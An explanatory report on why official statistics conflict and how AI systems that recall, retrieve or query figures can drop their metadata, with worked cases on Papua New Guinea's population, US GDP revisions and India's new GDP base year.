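# How AI systems used in policy analysis should report contested official statistics

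## What an official figure consists of, and how an AI system obtains one

Official statistics are the figures that governments and international organisations publish about populations, economies and living conditions. Ministries use them to set budgets, direct aid and judge whether a policy has worked. Many quantities have more than one official figure. Published figures differ on the population of Papua New Guinea, the growth of the American and Indian economies, the number of Indians in extreme poverty and the number of deaths in the war in Gaza. The OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mainly high-income countries) observed in July 2026 that policymakers and journalists increasingly look up such figures through chatbots and AI assistants. These systems select and summarise the underlying data in ways their users rarely see.

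The question "What was economic growth in the G7 countries last year?" could be answered from many sources and with different indicators. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025), a set of slides from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), shows twenty sources that a user might consult for a similar request, one for growth and inflation indicators. They include national agencies such as Statistics Canada, international bodies such as the World Bank, and commercial services such as Bloomberg. The list is incomplete, since it includes no agency from Japan, a G7 member. The next slide lists eleven indicators, which are quantities with exact definitions. Several concern prices, but "growth" alone could mean growth in gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what an economy produces), gross domestic income or consumer spending.

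Suppose the user wants a GDP figure from the IMF. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), which accompanied the April 2026 edition of its World Economic Outlook, puts G7 growth in 2025 at 1.5%. That figure compares the whole of 2025 with the whole of 2024. The same row also gives 1.4%, which compares the last quarter of 2025 with the last quarter of 2024. Six months earlier, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2025) had projected 1.4% for the whole-year measure and 1.3% for the last-quarter one. A user who sees "G7 growth in 2025: 1.4%, IMF" therefore cannot tell whether it is the older projection of whole-year growth or the newer figure for last-quarter growth.

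### The parts of a figure

A complete figure includes enough information to prevent that sort of confusion. The table lists its parts, with the IMF's 1.5% as the example.

| Part | What it settles | The IMF's 1.5% for the G7 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Which exactly defined quantity | Growth of real GDP, whole year on whole year |
| Producer | Who collected or calculated the figure | The IMF for the average; national agencies for the countries' own data |
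| Reference period | Which date or span of time | 2025, compared with 2024 |
| Vintage | Which edition | April 2026 |
| Unit and price base | In what units, and at which prices | Per cent, with price changes removed |
| Method | How the producer arrived at it | Average of seven growth rates, weighted by the size of each economy |
| Kind of number | Count, estimate, projection or nowcast | Estimate |

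Statisticians call this attached information metadata. It covers what a figure measures, for when, by what method and with what limits.

A relayer, unlike a producer, republishes figures that another body produced. One organisation can be both within a single table. The explanatory notes in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) describe national statistical agencies as the ultimate providers of historical data, so for German growth the IMF is largely a relayer. It produces the G7 average, which it calculates itself, and the figures for Libya's national accounts from 2020 to 2025, which its staff estimated. Other relayers then copy the IMF's figures. Hurree Gobin (2024), in *StatGPT*, an earlier IMF presentation, complained that official statistics are "redistributed and then redistributed some more", until users can no longer be sure which vintage they have or who owns it.

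Vintage is easy to confuse with reference period. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) put year-on-year growth across its member countries at 1.8% for the first quarter of 2026. In August the OECD (2026) revised that figure to 1.7%. The two figures are different vintages for the same reference period. A recent publication date also does not guarantee recent data. The IMF compiled its April tables from information available by 1 April and warned that they might not always match the latest national releases. The IMF has since published an October 2026 edition of its *World Economic Outlook* (2026), so the April figures are now one vintage among several.

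The price base matters because nominal GDP, which values output at the prices of the time, can grow through inflation alone. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes. Statisticians also periodically rebase national accounts, moving them to a new base year and usually adopting new sources and methods. When Nigeria moved its base year from 2010 to 2019 and included more of the digital and informal economy, its nominal GDP for 2019 rose by 40.8%, according to the IMF. Without the base year, a reader cannot tell whether a Nigerian GDP figure comes from before or after this revision. Rebasing can also leave a series break, a point where the definition or method changed, so analysts cannot directly compare the figures on either side.

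Readers take the kind of number for granted more often than any other part of a figure. A count is a total of individually recorded people or events, such as the deaths in a civil register. An estimate is a total inferred from a sample, a model or incomplete records. Official GDP figures are always estimates. A projection concerns the future. SDMX, the international standard for exchanging statistical data, has separate codes for estimates, which assess a quantity that already exists, and forecasts, which assess one that does not exist yet. A nowcast, which falls between the two, is an estimate of the present made before the data are in. *Nowcasts and WEO, WSJ Forecasts* (Chinn, 2026) plots reported GDP for the American economy on the same chart as nowcasts from the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and New York and forecasts from the IMF and a Wall Street Journal survey. Separate symbols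 distinguish these figures on a chart, but in a sentence they look alike because they are all percentages. The IMF prints its projections to the same decimal place as its historical figures "solely for convenience", and tells readers not to infer the same accuracy.

### Why two figures differ

Reading the definitions resolves many disagreements between official figures, because the figures measure different things. For Timor-Leste, the IMF's real GDP leaves out oil in the years before 2026, while its nominal GDP includes it. Two figures can also match while measuring different things, in which case neither confirms the other. The OECD's August release gave "annual" growth in the United States as 2.1%, and so did the IMF's April table, but the OECD was comparing the second quarter of 2026 with the second quarter of 2025, while the IMF was comparing 2025 with 2024.

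Figures with the same definition can also differ because they come from different vintages. The IMF's October 2025 tables show Japan's economy growing by 0.1% in 2024, but its April 2026 tables show it shrinking by 0.2%. Canada's growth for the same year rose from 1.6% to 2.0%. The G7 average for 2024 stayed at 1.7%, so a reader who followed only the average would have missed both revisions. *Communicating data uncertainty*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper on British GDP, explains that such revisions add newly available information and sometimes use better methods. Projections also change in response to events. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reported that the OECD raised its projection for world growth in 2026 from 2.9% in September to 3.2% in December after several economies did better than expected in the third quarter.

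Producers can also agree on the quantity and the period and still use different methods or data. World growth in 2025 was 3.4% in the IMF's main table and 2.9% in a line lower down. Both are averages of the same countries' growth rates. The difference lies in the weights. For the 3.4%, the IMF weighted each country by its GDP at purchasing power parity (PPP), a conversion rate between currencies that adjusts for differences in price levels. For the 2.9%, it used market exchange rates. Prices tend to be lower in poorer countries, so PPP makes their economies larger, and in 2025 they were growing faster: 4.4% for emerging and developing economies against 1.9% for advanced ones. If *w* is the weight of the advanced economies,

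world growth = *w* × 1.9 + (1 − *w*) × 4.4

and a weight of 0.4 gives 3.4%, a weight of 0.6 gives 2.9%. This is only a rough reconstruction, since changing the weights also shifts the averages inside each group, but it accounts for the gap without any error or any new data. Which set of weights is right depends on what the user wants to know.

Finally, one of the figures may be wrong. The OECD's *G20 GDP growth fourth quarter 2025* (2026) first gave 2025 growth as 0.2% for Italy and 0.5% for Germany. The two figures were swapped, and the OECD added a correction at the top of the release. *OECD GDP growth remains at 1.8% in 2025* (lisboeta.news, 2026) had already summarised the uncorrected text, so it has the countries swapped. The IMF's April tables agree with the corrected version. Comparing the two sources can help catch a copying error, but their agreement is weak evidence that the growth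 rates are accurate, because both organisations depend on the same national agencies.

Deliberate manipulation also belongs under this heading, but it is much harder to establish from outside, because someone who sees only the totals may be unable to tell falsified records from poor ones. For Venezuela, the IMF reports incomplete metadata and difficulty reconciling the reported indicators with economic developments, but it does not allege falsification. It relies on its own staff's estimates for most indicators from 2018 to 2025.

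### When a figure is contested

A figure is contested when informed parties disagree about which figure to use. The swapped German and Italian rates were never contested, since nobody defends the error. The OECD's forecast of 3.2% world growth in 2026 is hardly contested either, although the IMF projected 3.1% in October, as reported in Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). Forecasts made two months apart would be expected to differ by that much.

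Ordinary sampling error does not make a figure contested either. A survey that interviews only some households will miss the true value by some amount. Statisticians usually express this as a 95% confidence interval, which is a range made by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repeated samples, if its assumptions hold. The interval does not account for a badly drawn sample, a question that respondents misunderstood or a definition that half the users reject. Informed parties tend to argue about these problems.

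A VoxEU column sets out the economist Charles Manski's distinction between three types of uncertainty in official statistics. Transitory uncertainty shrinks as late data arrive. Permanent uncertainty comes from inadequate data collection, for instance when many people did not respond. Conceptual uncertainty concerns what a statistic means. An analyst facing transitory uncertainty can wait for the next release. Waiting will not resolve permanent or conceptual uncertainty, and anyone who reports a single figure in those cases takes a side, even if unintentionally.

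### Recall, retrieval and structured query

Users can recognise any of this only if the metadata reach them, and the OECD argues that they often do not. Information now passes through a series of digital intermediaries after it leaves the statistical office, and any of them can drop a reference period, a revision footnote or a note on method. Users may not see which institution produced the figure unless they ask. The OECD therefore concludes that quality is a property of the whole information chain, and that a figure can be accurate at source and still mislead the user.

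Omitting an asterisk can change what an official figure means. In February 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that growth in "OECD*" had increased to 1.7% in 2025, from 1.2% in 2024. In a footnote marked by the asterisk, it explained that the total excluded the United States, about a third of the OECD economy, because American data for the fourth quarter were not yet out. In March, with the United States included, the OECD reported that growth had remained stable at 1.8%. A minister who read the February sentence without the asterisk would think that growth across the OECD had picked up sharply, when on the fuller data it had not changed. The two rates for 2025 differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the minister could not detect the omission from the number alone.

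The OECD's argument is limited because it does not measure how often official figures lose their footnotes, and part of its evidence comes from a neighbouring field, ChatGPT's handling of retracted research articles. The problem also predates chatbots. The World Bank has pointed out that open data licences allow third parties to republish and transform official data without publishing detailed metadata. A figure may therefore have lost its footnotes before any AI system obtains it. What an AI system adds to the problem depends on how it obtained the figure.

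In recall, a language model gives a figure from its training without looking anything up. It has learned from a very large body of text which words are likely to follow others, and it produces a growth rate the same way it produces the rest of the sentence. According to Data Stewards' *Research radar StatGPT and the fourth wave of open data*, it predicts a plausible output and does not check whether a number is authoritative. Any part of the figure can therefore be wrong, including the value. The training text may well contain both +0.1% and −0.2% for Japan in 2024, along with any number of copies republished by others, and it contains nothing published after the training ended. A model can attach "IMF, April 2026" to its answer, but it generates that label by the same process as the number, so the label does not prove where the number came from.

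Retrieval means that the system finds the figure in documents or web pages while it answers. It typically runs a search and passes the text it finds to the language model, which writes a reply from that text. The user can then open the document and check the figure, which is a considerable advantage. Errors can still arise in choosing the document or reading it. The search may find a relayer's copy, an older edition or a release from before a correction. It may return the paragraph with the asterisk but not the footnote. In the IMF's table, a model that reads the G7 row a few columns off will report 1.4% instead of 1.5%. The 1.4% is a genuine IMF figure and is correctly attributed, but it is for a different indicator.

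A structured query is a precise request to a database, which returns the stored value. The language model translates the user's question into the database's terms (this dataset, this country group, real GDP growth, 2025), and the database supplies the number, so the model does not have to generate it. *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) describes an IMF system that works this way. The translation can still go wrong. As Hurree Gobin noted, people do not necessarily ask questions in the statistical language that official databases use. A user who types "growth" has not specified the whole-year or the last-quarter measure, so the model will choose one, and the database will return an exact figure that may not be the one the user meant.

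An AI system that retrieves a figure does not automatically get its metadata. The data portal of the European Central Bank (ECB) stores an observation's value, its status, its value before a series break, and any comments in four separate fields. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, attaches one-letter codes to individual values: "b" for a break in the series, "d" for a differing definition, "e" for an estimate, "f" for a forecast, and "p" for provisional. If a system requests or displays only the value field, it will reproduce a provisional estimate from just after a series break accurately, but without showing that the figure is provisional or that the series has a break.

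## The population of Papua New Guinea: estimates from 9 to 17 million

Papua New Guinea has no complete record of births and deaths. Its population figures come from censuses, projections from old censuses, and statistical models. In December 2022 the newspaper The Australian reported a leaked study for the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) that put the population at 17 million. The government's estimate was 9.4 million, according to The National's *Leaked report of PNG population an assumption, says Marape*. Prime Minister James Marape called the 17 million figure "an assumption" and said the true number was probably between 9 and 11 million.

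The dispute involves three other figures. Bourke and Allen (2021) put the population at 8.8 to 9.6 million in *Estimating the population of Papua New Guinea in 2020*. In July 2023, WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton, and the country's National Statistical Office released an estimate of 11.8 million. The 2024 census counted 10,185,363 people, a total the National Statistical Office published in November 2025 in *2024 National Population Census Final Figures*.

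| Figure | Producer | Reference period | Made public | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8 to 9.6 million | Bourke and Allen | Mid-2020 | January 2021 | Projection from the 2000 census |
| 9.4 million | Government | 2022 | By December 2022 | Not stated in press reports |
| 17 million | Study for UNFPA | Unclear | December 2022, by leak | Satellite modelling, housing data, household surveys |
| 11.8 million | WorldPop and the National Statistical Office | 2020–21 | July 2023 | Local counts extended by a model |
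| 10,185,363 | National Statistical Office | June to October 2024 | November 2025 | Census count |

The last two figures both come from the National Statistical Office. *Papua New Guinea head count begins amid census preparation concerns* (Joku, 2024) reported that the office's website still gave 11.7 million when counting began in June 2024. Anyone who asks for the office's figure could therefore receive either one.

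### Projecting from an old census

Where officials register births, deaths and migration reliably, statisticians can update a census by adding arrivals and subtracting departures. Bourke and Allen could not do this for Papua New Guinea, so they applied a growth rate to an old count:

*N* = *N*₀(1 + *r*)^*t*

Here *N*₀ is the old count, *r* the annual growth rate and *t* the number of years. They chose the 2000 census, which counted 5,190,786 people, because the 1990 census had missed many people and the 2011 census had a poor reputation. The table shows their results for 2020. Its last column gives the same formula's results for 2024.

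| Growth rate | Period in which it was observed | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1966–2000 | 8.51 million | 9.39 million |
| 2.7% | 1980–2000 | 8.84 million | 9.84 million |
| 3.1% | 2000–2011 | 9.56 million | 10.80 million |

The highest and lowest growth rates differ by only 0.6 percentage points, but after twenty years they give populations more than a million people apart. Each tenth of a point adds about 170,000 people. Bourke and Allen rejected 2.5% as too low and thought the true figure was nearer the top of the remaining range, since some provincial counts had found people whom the census missed. However, their upper figure of 3.1% depends on the 2011 census, which they considered unreliable.

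The formula can also test the leaked figure. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, pointed out that the population would have had to grow by 5.5% a year from 2000 to reach 17 million by 2022. The world's fastest-growing population, that of the United Arab Emirates, is growing at 4.7%, according to World Bank data in Hürriyet Daily News' *Booming Papua New Guinea eyes ‘three child’ policy*. This test assumes that the 2000 census was roughly right. If the population reached 17 million by growing at 3.1% a year, that census must have missed about 3.5 million of 8.7 million people, which is also hard to believe. The test also casts some doubt on the published 11.8 million, which requires growth of 4.0% a year between 2000 and 2021.

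### How WorldPop arrived at 11.8 million

WorldPop started from recent local counts. Rotarians Against Malaria, a charity, surveys households before it distributes bed nets. Its surveys from 2019 to 2021 supplied usable counts for 15,468 census units, the small areas into which the statistical office divides the country. A 2021 listing of urban buildings covered 1,959 units, including some that the surveys had also covered. WorldPop's *Modelled Population Estimates for Papua New Guinea, version 1.0* (2023) puts the combined coverage at 16,903 of 32,100 units. The researchers had to estimate the populations of the other 15,197.

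To do so, they needed to know where people lived. A machine-learning program classified satellite images, with pixels about five metres wide, into roads, buildings and everything else. The researchers turned the result into a measure of how much building each unit contained. Trees hide many villages from satellites, though, and Nnanatu, Bonnie and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating small area population from health intervention campaign surveys*, explain that hidden buildings can inflate the population estimate. The reason lies in the ratio that the model learns:

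people per building = people counted ÷ buildings detected

Suppose a forest village has 100 people in 20 houses, but satellite images show only five of the houses. The ratio is then 20 people per house instead of five. If the model applies that ratio to an open valley with 100 visible houses, it will estimate 2,000 people there instead of 500. A WorldPop poster gives a real example from the Middle Sepik, where the malaria survey recorded 891 people, far more than the satellite map suggested.

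The researchers therefore used two models. The first predicts how much building each unit really contains from 13 characteristics, including slope, rainfall, night-time lights and distance to roads. The second predicts the number of people per building from 15 characteristics and from patterns in nearby units. Multiplying the two predictions gives a population estimate for each unit, and these estimates add up to 11.78 million people.

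Both models are Bayesian, meaning they combine prior assumptions with data to produce a range of plausible values. The 95% credible interval for the national total is 11.64 to 12.03 million. If the model and its data are sound, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. The range is very narrow for a country where almost half the units had no count. One reason is that Nnanatu and colleagues passed only the average building prediction from the first model to the second, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty about hidden buildings.

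The interval also cannot correct for bias in the original counts, and WorldPop warned that systematic biases probably remained. *Advances in small area population estimation* (Tatem, Boo and colleagues, 2026), a review by several of the same researchers, notes that bed-net campaigns can produce inflated household sizes. Families have a reason to overstate their numbers if larger households receive more nets. The review does not claim that this happened in Papua New Guinea, but it describes a similar model for Zambia whose 2019 estimates tended to exceed the 2022 census counts, even though the population had three more years to grow before the census.

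### Why related work could have produced 17 million

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Mapping the Unseen* reports that the government suppressed the study behind the 17 million estimate, so any explanation of the gap is partly inference. The article treats the 17 million as an initial finding and the July 2023 figure as its revision. WorldPop's *Intercensal modelled population estimates for Papua New Guinea* describes a UNFPA-funded project that ran from August 2021 to July 2023. The leak came in the middle of that project, which is consistent with the article's account. Press accounts of the leaked study also mention the same kinds of data that WorldPop used.

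A missing correction for tree cover could explain at least some of the difference. Nnanatu and colleagues also ran a conventional one-step model, which assumes that the satellite detected every building, and it gave higher and less certain totals for most provinces. An early version built this way might have been far too high, but this is conjecture, since their article does not link the one-step model to the leaked figure. Political pressure is another possible explanation, because a larger population would have made the country look poorer. WorldPop published its code and a description of its method, so outsiders can examine the reasoning, but they cannot easily rerun the model because the satellite layer and the local counts are not openly available.

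Critics were objecting to the figure of 17 million, and only some of their objections apply to the published estimate. The Lowy Institute doubted that satellite modelling would work in a country where 92 of 96 districts are rural, and suspected that the study had taken household sizes from the 2011 census. Census officials objected that house-like structures outside the towns do not reliably correspond to households. The published model took its ratios from counts made between 2019 and 2021, so the objection about the 2011 census does not apply to it. The rural objection still applies, because the correction for tree cover is a prediction.

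### Doubts about the censuses

When the National Statistical Office released its estimate of 11.8 million, it said in *National Population Estimate 2021* that the estimate did not replace a census, which it called the most reliable source. But recent censuses have had serious problems. In 2011 the office had neither a proper list of households nor senior staff with census experience, according to the Lowy Institute. The errors seem to have gone in both directions. Bourke and Allen report that later counts in Western Province suggested a gross undercount, but they also found it extremely unlikely that the small town of Tari had 39,000 residents, as the census recorded.

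The 2024 census had half its forecast budget and lasted until October, although the government had planned to finish it in two weeks. In August, enumerators in the capital were withholding their data in a pay dispute (Joku, 2024, *PNG census woes deepen as unpaid enumerators withhold data*). The questionnaire had only six questions. Michael Kabuni, a doctoral student at the Australian National University, said it fell short of UN standards (RNZ, 2025, *Papua New Guinea's population surpasses 10 million, census data reveals*).

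A short questionnaire limits what a census can measure about schooling or work, but it does not make the headcount wrong. The four months of counting are a bigger problem for the total, because enumerators recorded people where they found them and could have counted someone who moved during that time twice, or not at all. They also visited 30,419 census units, 1,681 fewer than the 32,100 on WorldPop's map. The office may just have redrawn some boundaries, but if enumerators did miss 1,681 units of average size, the census left out about 560,000 people.

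At the census's growth rate of 2.6% a year, the 2021 estimate of 11.8 million would have grown to 12.7 million by 2024, 2.5 million more than the census counted. The Highlands account for more than half of the difference between the two published totals, with 4.57 million people in the 2021 estimate and 3.63 million in the census. Enumerators may have missed people in remote or violent areas, or the model may have placed too many people there. The National Statistical Office listed an evaluation of the census among its next steps for 2025–26, which could help to settle the question. Dumavi (2026) reported in *NSO RELEASES 2024 PROVINCIAL CENSUS FIGURES REPORT* that the office restated the total unchanged in November 2026.

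The census booklet gives two different annual growth rates since 2011. One is 2.6%, and the other is a "higher" 3.1%, which it says changes in coverage have probably inflated. The rate calculated from the census counts is 2.6%, while 3.1% matches the rate for 2000 to 2011. RNZ repeated both rates and miscopied the number of women and girls, so its male and female figures do not add up to the total.

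### The UN series and GDP per head

The UN's main population series, *World Population Prospects*, does not include the census results. The current edition came out on 11 July 2024, according to IISD, a sustainable-development think tank, while enumerators were still counting. In September 2026 the UN Population Division still presented it as the flagship edition. The World Bank takes much of its population data from the UN, and World Report Now's *Papua New Guinea*, which republishes World Bank data, gives 10.8 million for 2025. Adding a year's growth to the census count gives about 10.5 million. The similarity of the two figures only weakly supports the census, because a projection from earlier censuses also leaves out the people they missed.

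GDP per head is GDP divided by population, so an error in the population figure distorts it by the same factor. World Report Now puts GDP in 2025 at $32.5 billion. The table divides that amount by each population estimate, with estimates for earlier years projected to 2025 at 2.6% annual growth. It treats the 17 million estimate as a figure for 2022.

| Starting figure | Population in 2025 | GDP per head |
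|---|---|---|
| Government estimate, 9.4 million | 10.2 million | $3,200 |
| Census, 10.19 million | 10.5 million | $3,110 |
| World Bank series | 10.8 million | $3,020 |
| WorldPop estimate, 11.8 million | 13.1 million | $2,490 |
| Leaked estimate, 17 million | 18.4 million | $1,770 |

Choosing the WorldPop estimate over the census lowers calculated GDP per head by a fifth. Mixing the two is worse, because an analyst who used the WorldPop population for 2021 and the census-based one for 2025 would find a rise of about 13% in GDP per head from the switch alone. These figures do not support the Lowy Institute's argument that a population of 17 million would move the country into the World Bank's low-income group, since the threshold has been a little over $1,100 of national income per head.

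Growth rates also affect policy. In November 2026, Marape said the government would encourage families to have no more than three children. Hürriyet Daily News reported two growth rates, 2.6% from the statistical office and about 3% from the National Research Institute. The population doubles in 27 years at 2.6% and in about 23 years at 3%.

### What an analyst could say in January 2023, and can say now

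In January 2023, the last credible census was more than twenty years old. Projecting Bourke and Allen's range to mid-2022 gives 9.3 to 10.2 million. An analyst could defensibly have said that the population was probably between 9 and 11 million, based on projections from old censuses. The analyst could also have mentioned a leaked UN-commissioned study that estimated 17 million, noting that its method was not public and that it implied implausibly fast growth. Giving only the 9.4 million figure would have hidden how old the underlying count was.

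An analyst can now report that the census counted 10,185,363 people between June and October 2024. The analyst should add that the count may have missed people, especially in the Highlands, and that the office that ran the census had published an estimate of 11.8 million for 2021. The analyst can give GDP per head in 2025 as about $3,100 using the census, and note that the WorldPop estimate would lower it to about $2,500. A health ministry ordering vaccines may prefer to plan for the larger population, because running out could be worse than having doses left over.

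## GDP: successive estimates in the United States and a new base year in India

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) revises its official GDP estimates on a schedule. It releases an advance estimate about 30 days after a quarter ends, a second estimate after about 60 days and a third after about 90. Each autumn it also revises several past years. In a review of its own reliability, BEA (2026) explained that the most comprehensive sources, such as tax records, can take months or years to arrive. If the bureau waited for the full economic census, it could publish GDP only once every five years.

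India's statistics ministry revises its figures on a schedule too. In February 2026 it also moved its national accounts to a new base year, which changed past growth rates that many users had considered settled.

### One American quarter in four vintages

The table lists the successive estimates of US GDP growth for the second quarter of 2025 (April to June). Jain's *GDP Grows At 3.3% In Q2* reported the first revision, and Stocktwits' *US GDP Growth Revised Up To 3.8% In Q2* reported the second. The current figure comes from a chart in Brown's (2026) Axios article, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*.

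| Estimate | Released | Growth, annualised | Main new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | July 2025 | 3.0% | Incomplete data, with BEA's extrapolations filling the gaps |
| Second | August 2025 | 3.3% | Later survey and customs data, especially on trade and inventories |
| Third | September 2025 | 3.8% | Fuller surveys, plus that year's annual update |
| Next annual update | September 2026 | 4.0% | More complete source data and improved methods for 2021 onwards |

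All four figures are annualised, meaning that they show how much GDP would grow in a year if it kept up the quarter's pace. If *q* is growth during the quarter,

annualised growth = (1 + *q*)⁴ − 1

A rate of 3.8% therefore means that the economy grew by about 0.9% between the first and second quarters. The revision from 3.0% to 3.8% added only about 0.2% to the quarter's output. India's headline rate is a different indicator, because it compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. By that measure, American growth in the third quarter of 2026 was about 2.2%, although the headline rate was 4.3%. This calculation uses BEA's June figure for the first quarter of 2026, which the annual update may have changed since.

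The largest early gaps are in trade and inventories, which are volatile. *Reliability of GDP and Related NIPA Estimates* (BEA, 2002) describes how BEA replaces its extrapolations for the quarter's third month with survey and customs data in the second estimate. The annual update goes further back, and BEA (2026) announced that the September 2026 update would cover most statistics from the first quarter of 2021 to the first quarter of 2026. About every five years, a comprehensive update can also change concepts and definitions.

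The revisions for the second quarter of 2025 also changed the explanation of growth. Trade stood out in the August estimate. Jain reported that net exports had contributed nearly five percentage points to growth, the most on record. In September, BEA raised its estimate of growth in consumer spending from 1.6% to 2.5%, and in final sales to private domestic purchasers, which combine consumer spending with private fixed investment, from 1.9% to 2.9%. An analyst who had used the August figures to argue that American demand was weak would have had to reconsider a month later.

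Successive revisions can move in opposite directions. BEA first put growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 2.0%. In May, it lowered the rate to 1.6%, mainly because of weaker investment and consumer spending, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026). In June, it raised the rate to 2.1% because imports had been lower than it thought. BEA subtracts imports when it calculates GDP, since the spending figures include foreign goods. Someone who looked only at the May estimate would have seen a noticeably weaker economy than the first or third estimate showed.

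### How large the revisions are

BEA found that estimated GDP growth changed by an average of 0.52 percentage points between the advance and third estimates from 2000 to 2024. The bureau considers the early estimates reliable because revisions are generally small and do not substantively change the overall picture. It found that the average revision had more than halved since 2010–2014.

However, estimates continue to change after the third one. BEA (2023) gave an average revision, ignoring direction, of 0.6 points from the advance to the third estimate and 1.2 points from the advance to the latest available one. The larger number includes changes in method and definition as well as mistakes in the early data, but it is the better guide to how much today's figure may change in a few years.

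The bureau has also used past revisions to calculate a range. For 1996–2018, BEA (2021) found that the second estimate was on average 0.10 points higher than the advance estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.63. If revisions follow a normal distribution, 90% of them should fall within

0.10 ± 1.645 × 0.63 = 0.10 ± 1.04 percentage points

BEA calls this a confidence interval for the mean revision, but the formula describes the spread of individual revisions. An interval for the mean would be much narrower, because averaging many quarters reduces the uncertainty. The wider range is more useful for interpreting a single new estimate. BEA's advance estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4%, which gives a range of about 2.5% to 4.5% for the second estimate. The second estimate, published in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), was 4.3%.

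That revision of 0.9 points was well above the average. For the second quarter of 2026, BEA (2026) gave 1.5% in both the advance and second estimates, but the third estimate, released on the day of the annual update, was 2.2%.

Some revisions change the sign of the growth rate. In June 2025, BEA reported that the economy had shrunk at an annualised rate of 0.5% in the first quarter of that year. Brown's chart now shows growth of 0.1%. The difference is well within the normal size of revisions, but it changes the headline, and a language model trained on the older articles may still repeat that the economy shrank.

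### The dismissal of the labour statistics commissioner

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) revises its monthly jobs figures because it first publishes them before many of the employers in its survey have replied. On 1 August 2025, it reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and it lowered its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, alleging without evidence that the figures were rigged to make him and other Republicans look bad. Statisticians replied that such revisions are routine and that career staff compile the figures before the commissioner sees them. William Beach, Trump's first-term appointee to the post, called the dismissal groundless. The bureau's first figures for May and June had also made the administration's record look better than the later data did, which fits the charge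 badly. Once a year, BLS also corrects its survey against unemployment insurance tax records, which cover nearly all jobs. In September 2025, the preliminary version of this benchmark revision lowered employment in March 2025 by 911,000; the final revision, in February 2026, was just under 900,000. The White House treated the September figure as proof that the bureau was failing. The figure was good evidence that the survey had overestimated hiring, mostly during President Biden's last year in office, but the bureau found and published the error through its own routine check, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to deceive.

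### What changes when India moves its base year

India's Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation (MoSPI) adds newer data in an ordinary annual revision but keeps its concepts and sources the same, so that years remain comparable. When it rebases, it can also change the concepts and sources, as its *Press Note on New Series of GDP Estimates with Base Year 2022-23* (2026) explains. The ministry moved its base year from 2004–05 to 2011–12 in January 2015, and to 2022–23 in February 2026 (Indian fiscal years run from April to March).

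A new base year changes how much each product counts in real GDP, which values output at base-year prices. If mobile data was expensive in 2011–12 and has since become cheap, the old base gives too much weight to growth in mobile data. The longer a country keeps the same base, the more its relative prices are likely to have changed.

Data sources often matter more than the weights. In 2015, MoSPI began making much wider use of the accounts that companies file with the government. In 2026, it changed how it measures informal businesses, which account for a large part of the economy. MoSPI's *Understanding the New Series of GDP* (2026) explains that the ministry used to take data on these businesses from base-year surveys and project the figures forward using growth between past surveys or related indicators. The ministry now uses two annual surveys, one of unincorporated enterprises and one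 of the labour force. It also divides the output of companies with several lines of business among the relevant industries instead of assigning it all to the main one. For household spending, it makes more use of the national consumption survey, which also underlies India's poverty estimates.

The table shows real GDP growth for the same years on the old and new bases. The new figures are those MoSPI published when it introduced each base.

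| Fiscal year | Old base | New base | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 4.7% | 5.1% | +0.4 |
| 2013–14 | 5.0% | 6.9% | +1.9 |
| 2023–24 | 9.2% | 7.2% | −2.0 |
| 2024–25 | 6.5% | 7.1% | +0.6 |

Press reports in 2015 often gave the old rate for 2013–14 as 4.7%. That rate was for GDP at factor cost, which leaves out taxes on products, while the new 6.9% was for GDP at market prices, which includes them. The old rate at market prices was 5.0%, as the table shows, so comparing two different indicators made the effect of rebasing look larger than it was.

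The 2026 change also affects the trend in growth. On the old base, India's growth fell sharply, from 9.2% in 2023–24 to 6.5% in 2024–25, but on the new base it hardly changed. A finance minister who thought in 2025 that the economy needed a stimulus could have cited a slowdown that the official series no longer shows.

A small revision to total GDP can include much larger revisions to individual industries. The new series lowered nominal GDP in 2024–25 by 3.8%, from about ₹331 trillion to ₹318 trillion. It lowered the estimated output of trade, hotels, transport and communication by 24.0% and raised that of finance, real estate and professional services by 9.7%. MoSPI attributes the reduction in trade and transport mainly to using the new surveys instead of projections. This suggests that the old projections had substantially overestimated informal business activity in those industries.

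### How price adjustment can create or remove growth

Analysts have argued most about how MoSPI adjusts for price changes. An industry's gross value added is the value of its output minus the value of the materials and services it uses up. GDP is the sum of gross value added across industries, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies. To obtain real value added, statisticians can divide nominal value added by one price index (single deflation), or adjust output and inputs for price changes separately and then subtract inputs from output (double deflation).

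PIB's *Understanding Q1 2026-27 GDP Estimates* (2026), a set of answers from the Indian government's press office, works through an example. An industry's output rises from 1,000 to 1,200 while its inputs rise from 800 to 976, so its nominal value added rises from 200 to 224. Over the same time, output prices rise by 10% and input prices by 14%. Under double deflation,

real value added = 1,200 ÷ 1.10 − 976 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 235

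which is growth of about 17%. Single deflation with the output price index gives 224 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 204, or growth of 2%. The underlying transactions are identical in the two calculations.

The bias reverses when input prices fall. Suppose a factory's output, input quantities and selling prices stay the same from one year to the next, but its inputs become 10% cheaper. Its input costs fall from 800 to 720, so its nominal value added rises from 200 to 280. Single deflation records this as 40% growth, while double deflation correctly records none. This matters for India because oil and other commodity prices fell steeply between 2014 and 2016, when MoSPI still used single deflation for manufacturing.

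However, double deflation needs good price data. In PIB's example, if the input price index were 113 instead of 114, growth would be about 14% instead of 17%. A one-point error in the index would change growth by almost four points, because value added is a small difference between two large amounts.

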